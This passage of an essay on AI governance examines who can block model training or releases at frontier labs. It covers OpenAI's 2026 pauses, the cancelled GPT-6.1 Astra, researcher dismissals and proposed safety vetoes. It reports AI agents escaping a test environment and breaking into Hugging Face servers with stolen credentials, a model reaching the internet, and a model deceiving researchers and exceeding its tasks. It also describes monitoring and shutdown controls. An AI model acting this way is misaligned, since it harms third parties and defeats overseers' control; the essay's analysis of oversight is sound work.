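The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025 required both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to determine that a model's safeguards were adequate. They then had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. Read literally, this let the officer block a release by withholding agreement, but the policy did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders and its chief science officer. A founder is hard to intimidate, but Kaplan also owns a share of the company and so gains when its products succeed. The economic models imply that a risk manager on flat pay would be a better choice.

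An officer who enforces such a policy can refuse only on the grounds it provides, and the company can change those grounds. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short, regardless of what its competitors did.

At Google DeepMind, committees decide whether a model can launch. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025, a model that reaches a critical level of capability needs a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. The company can release the model for general use only after a governance body has found the case adequate. This again puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. The framework does not name an individual with a veto or specify whether Google's senior executives can overrule that body.

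### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

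At that level, the question of who can refuse applies to training as well as launches, because the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had any such model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model, able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

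OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. In tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model had not met the company's bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It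 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is a real launch veto, and it ran against the company's commercial interest. It also suggests that OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But the evidence was stronger this time. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, pointed to poor scores on alignment tests, so nobody had to weigh a tester's unease against good numbers. Cancelling also did less commercial harm than it might have, because OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models that month. The reports do not establish whether leadership gave way to a safety official's refusal or made the decision itself. The first would be better evidence that safety staff can stop a launch that executives want.

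Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The US government has intervened at least once, when it asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). That was only a request, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the federal review that OpenAI and Anthropic face as voluntary, with its details unpublished. An outside reviewer would not profit from a launch, but like a drug regulator, it might take more blame for a harmful release than for a needless delay.

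#### New reviews and a faster stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

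A central system can also stop research models on command. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself breaks down, so models don't keep running unwatched. This avoids the failure at Citigroup, where orders kept flowing after a control had silently switched off. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and a faster stop would not have helped Columbia's managers, who had more than two weeks.

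OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. If OpenAI enforces this, the lack of an argument for safety will be enough to stop a run, without proof of danger. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Until they are, someone still has to decide how strong the argument must be for a run to continue.

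The pauses are also weak evidence of lasting restraint. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, considered the August effort genuine but thought its duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Both of its pauses followed incidents, when the case for stopping was easiest to make.

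### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A person with the right to object may still lose their job over how they object. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides.

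OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what the employees had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

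The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A company with dangerous technology needs to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule. But a company that wanted to punish dissent could give the same explanation, and confidentiality would keep outsiders from checking it. The same uncertainty remains about Paul Moore's dispute with HBOS.

The effect on other staff depends only partly on the answer. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissal has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Employees who cannot tell which conversations with outside evaluators might end their careers have a reason to talk to evaluators less, much like the risk managers who stay silent in Kishore's model. Clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that risk without giving up confidentiality.

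OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. An assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI might be lenient, and a cooling-off period can weaken that hope. The assessors' role is to evaluate, so their influence on a launch depends on whether the people deciding listen to them or the public learns what they found.

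### Would a formal veto help?

One proposal would give the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the head of its Preparedness team a veto over training and release. Each could then stop a launch without persuading the chief executive. The NASA equivalent would be to make Scolese's and O'Connor's refusal final.

The main objection to a veto is that it changes who gets appointed. An executive risks little by appointing a stubborn, perceptive critic as an adviser, because the executive can ignore the advice. If the same post comes with a veto, the executive has a reason to choose somebody more accommodating. The fair comparison is therefore between the critic without a veto and the more accommodating person with one.

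Suppose a company proposes ten dangerous launches over several years. An independent-minded adviser without a veto recognises eight of them and persuades the chief executive to stop five. If the post came with a veto, the company would appoint somebody weaker, who recognised and was willing to block only four, so one more dangerous launch would go ahead. But if the chief executive would have listened to the adviser only twice, the weaker appointee would stop two more dangerous launches than the adviser.

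A veto therefore makes the most difference where executives ignore advice. Those executives also have the strongest reason to appoint someone who will never use it. The calculation does not show which effect is larger, and nobody seems to have measured it. NASA offers a single hopeful case, where two senior appointees refused a launch that their administrator wanted. But he could overrule them, so he had little reason to avoid appointing people who might refuse.

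The objection is weaker than it looks for OpenAI, because selection can already favour agreeable people there. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group every year, and an executive who finds a member's persistent advice tiresome can decline to reappoint that member. Withholding a veto from the group reduces the temptation to do this but does not remove it.

Leadership can also abolish the post that holds the veto. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team days after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. If the team's head had held a veto, the company would have had to transfer it to someone else or let it lapse.

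Both problems arise because the people who want to launch control the safety post. The Columbia board's recommendation addresses this. A company could have its outside directors appoint the safety lead for a fixed term of several years, set the budget and approve any dismissal. Executives would then have less chance to pick an accommodating candidate, and the safety lead would have less reason to please them. The directors might still choose badly, particularly if executives draw up the list of candidates.

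The board's safety committee could also be allowed to overrule a refusal if it gives its reasons in writing. That would protect the company against a safety lead who blocks too much, which is a serious risk when a correct veto leaves no visible benefit to weigh against the delay. Executives would also be less afraid to appoint a strong critic, since the committee could correct a bad refusal. The committee would be better informed too, because it would learn of every refusal, whether or not management wanted to mention it.
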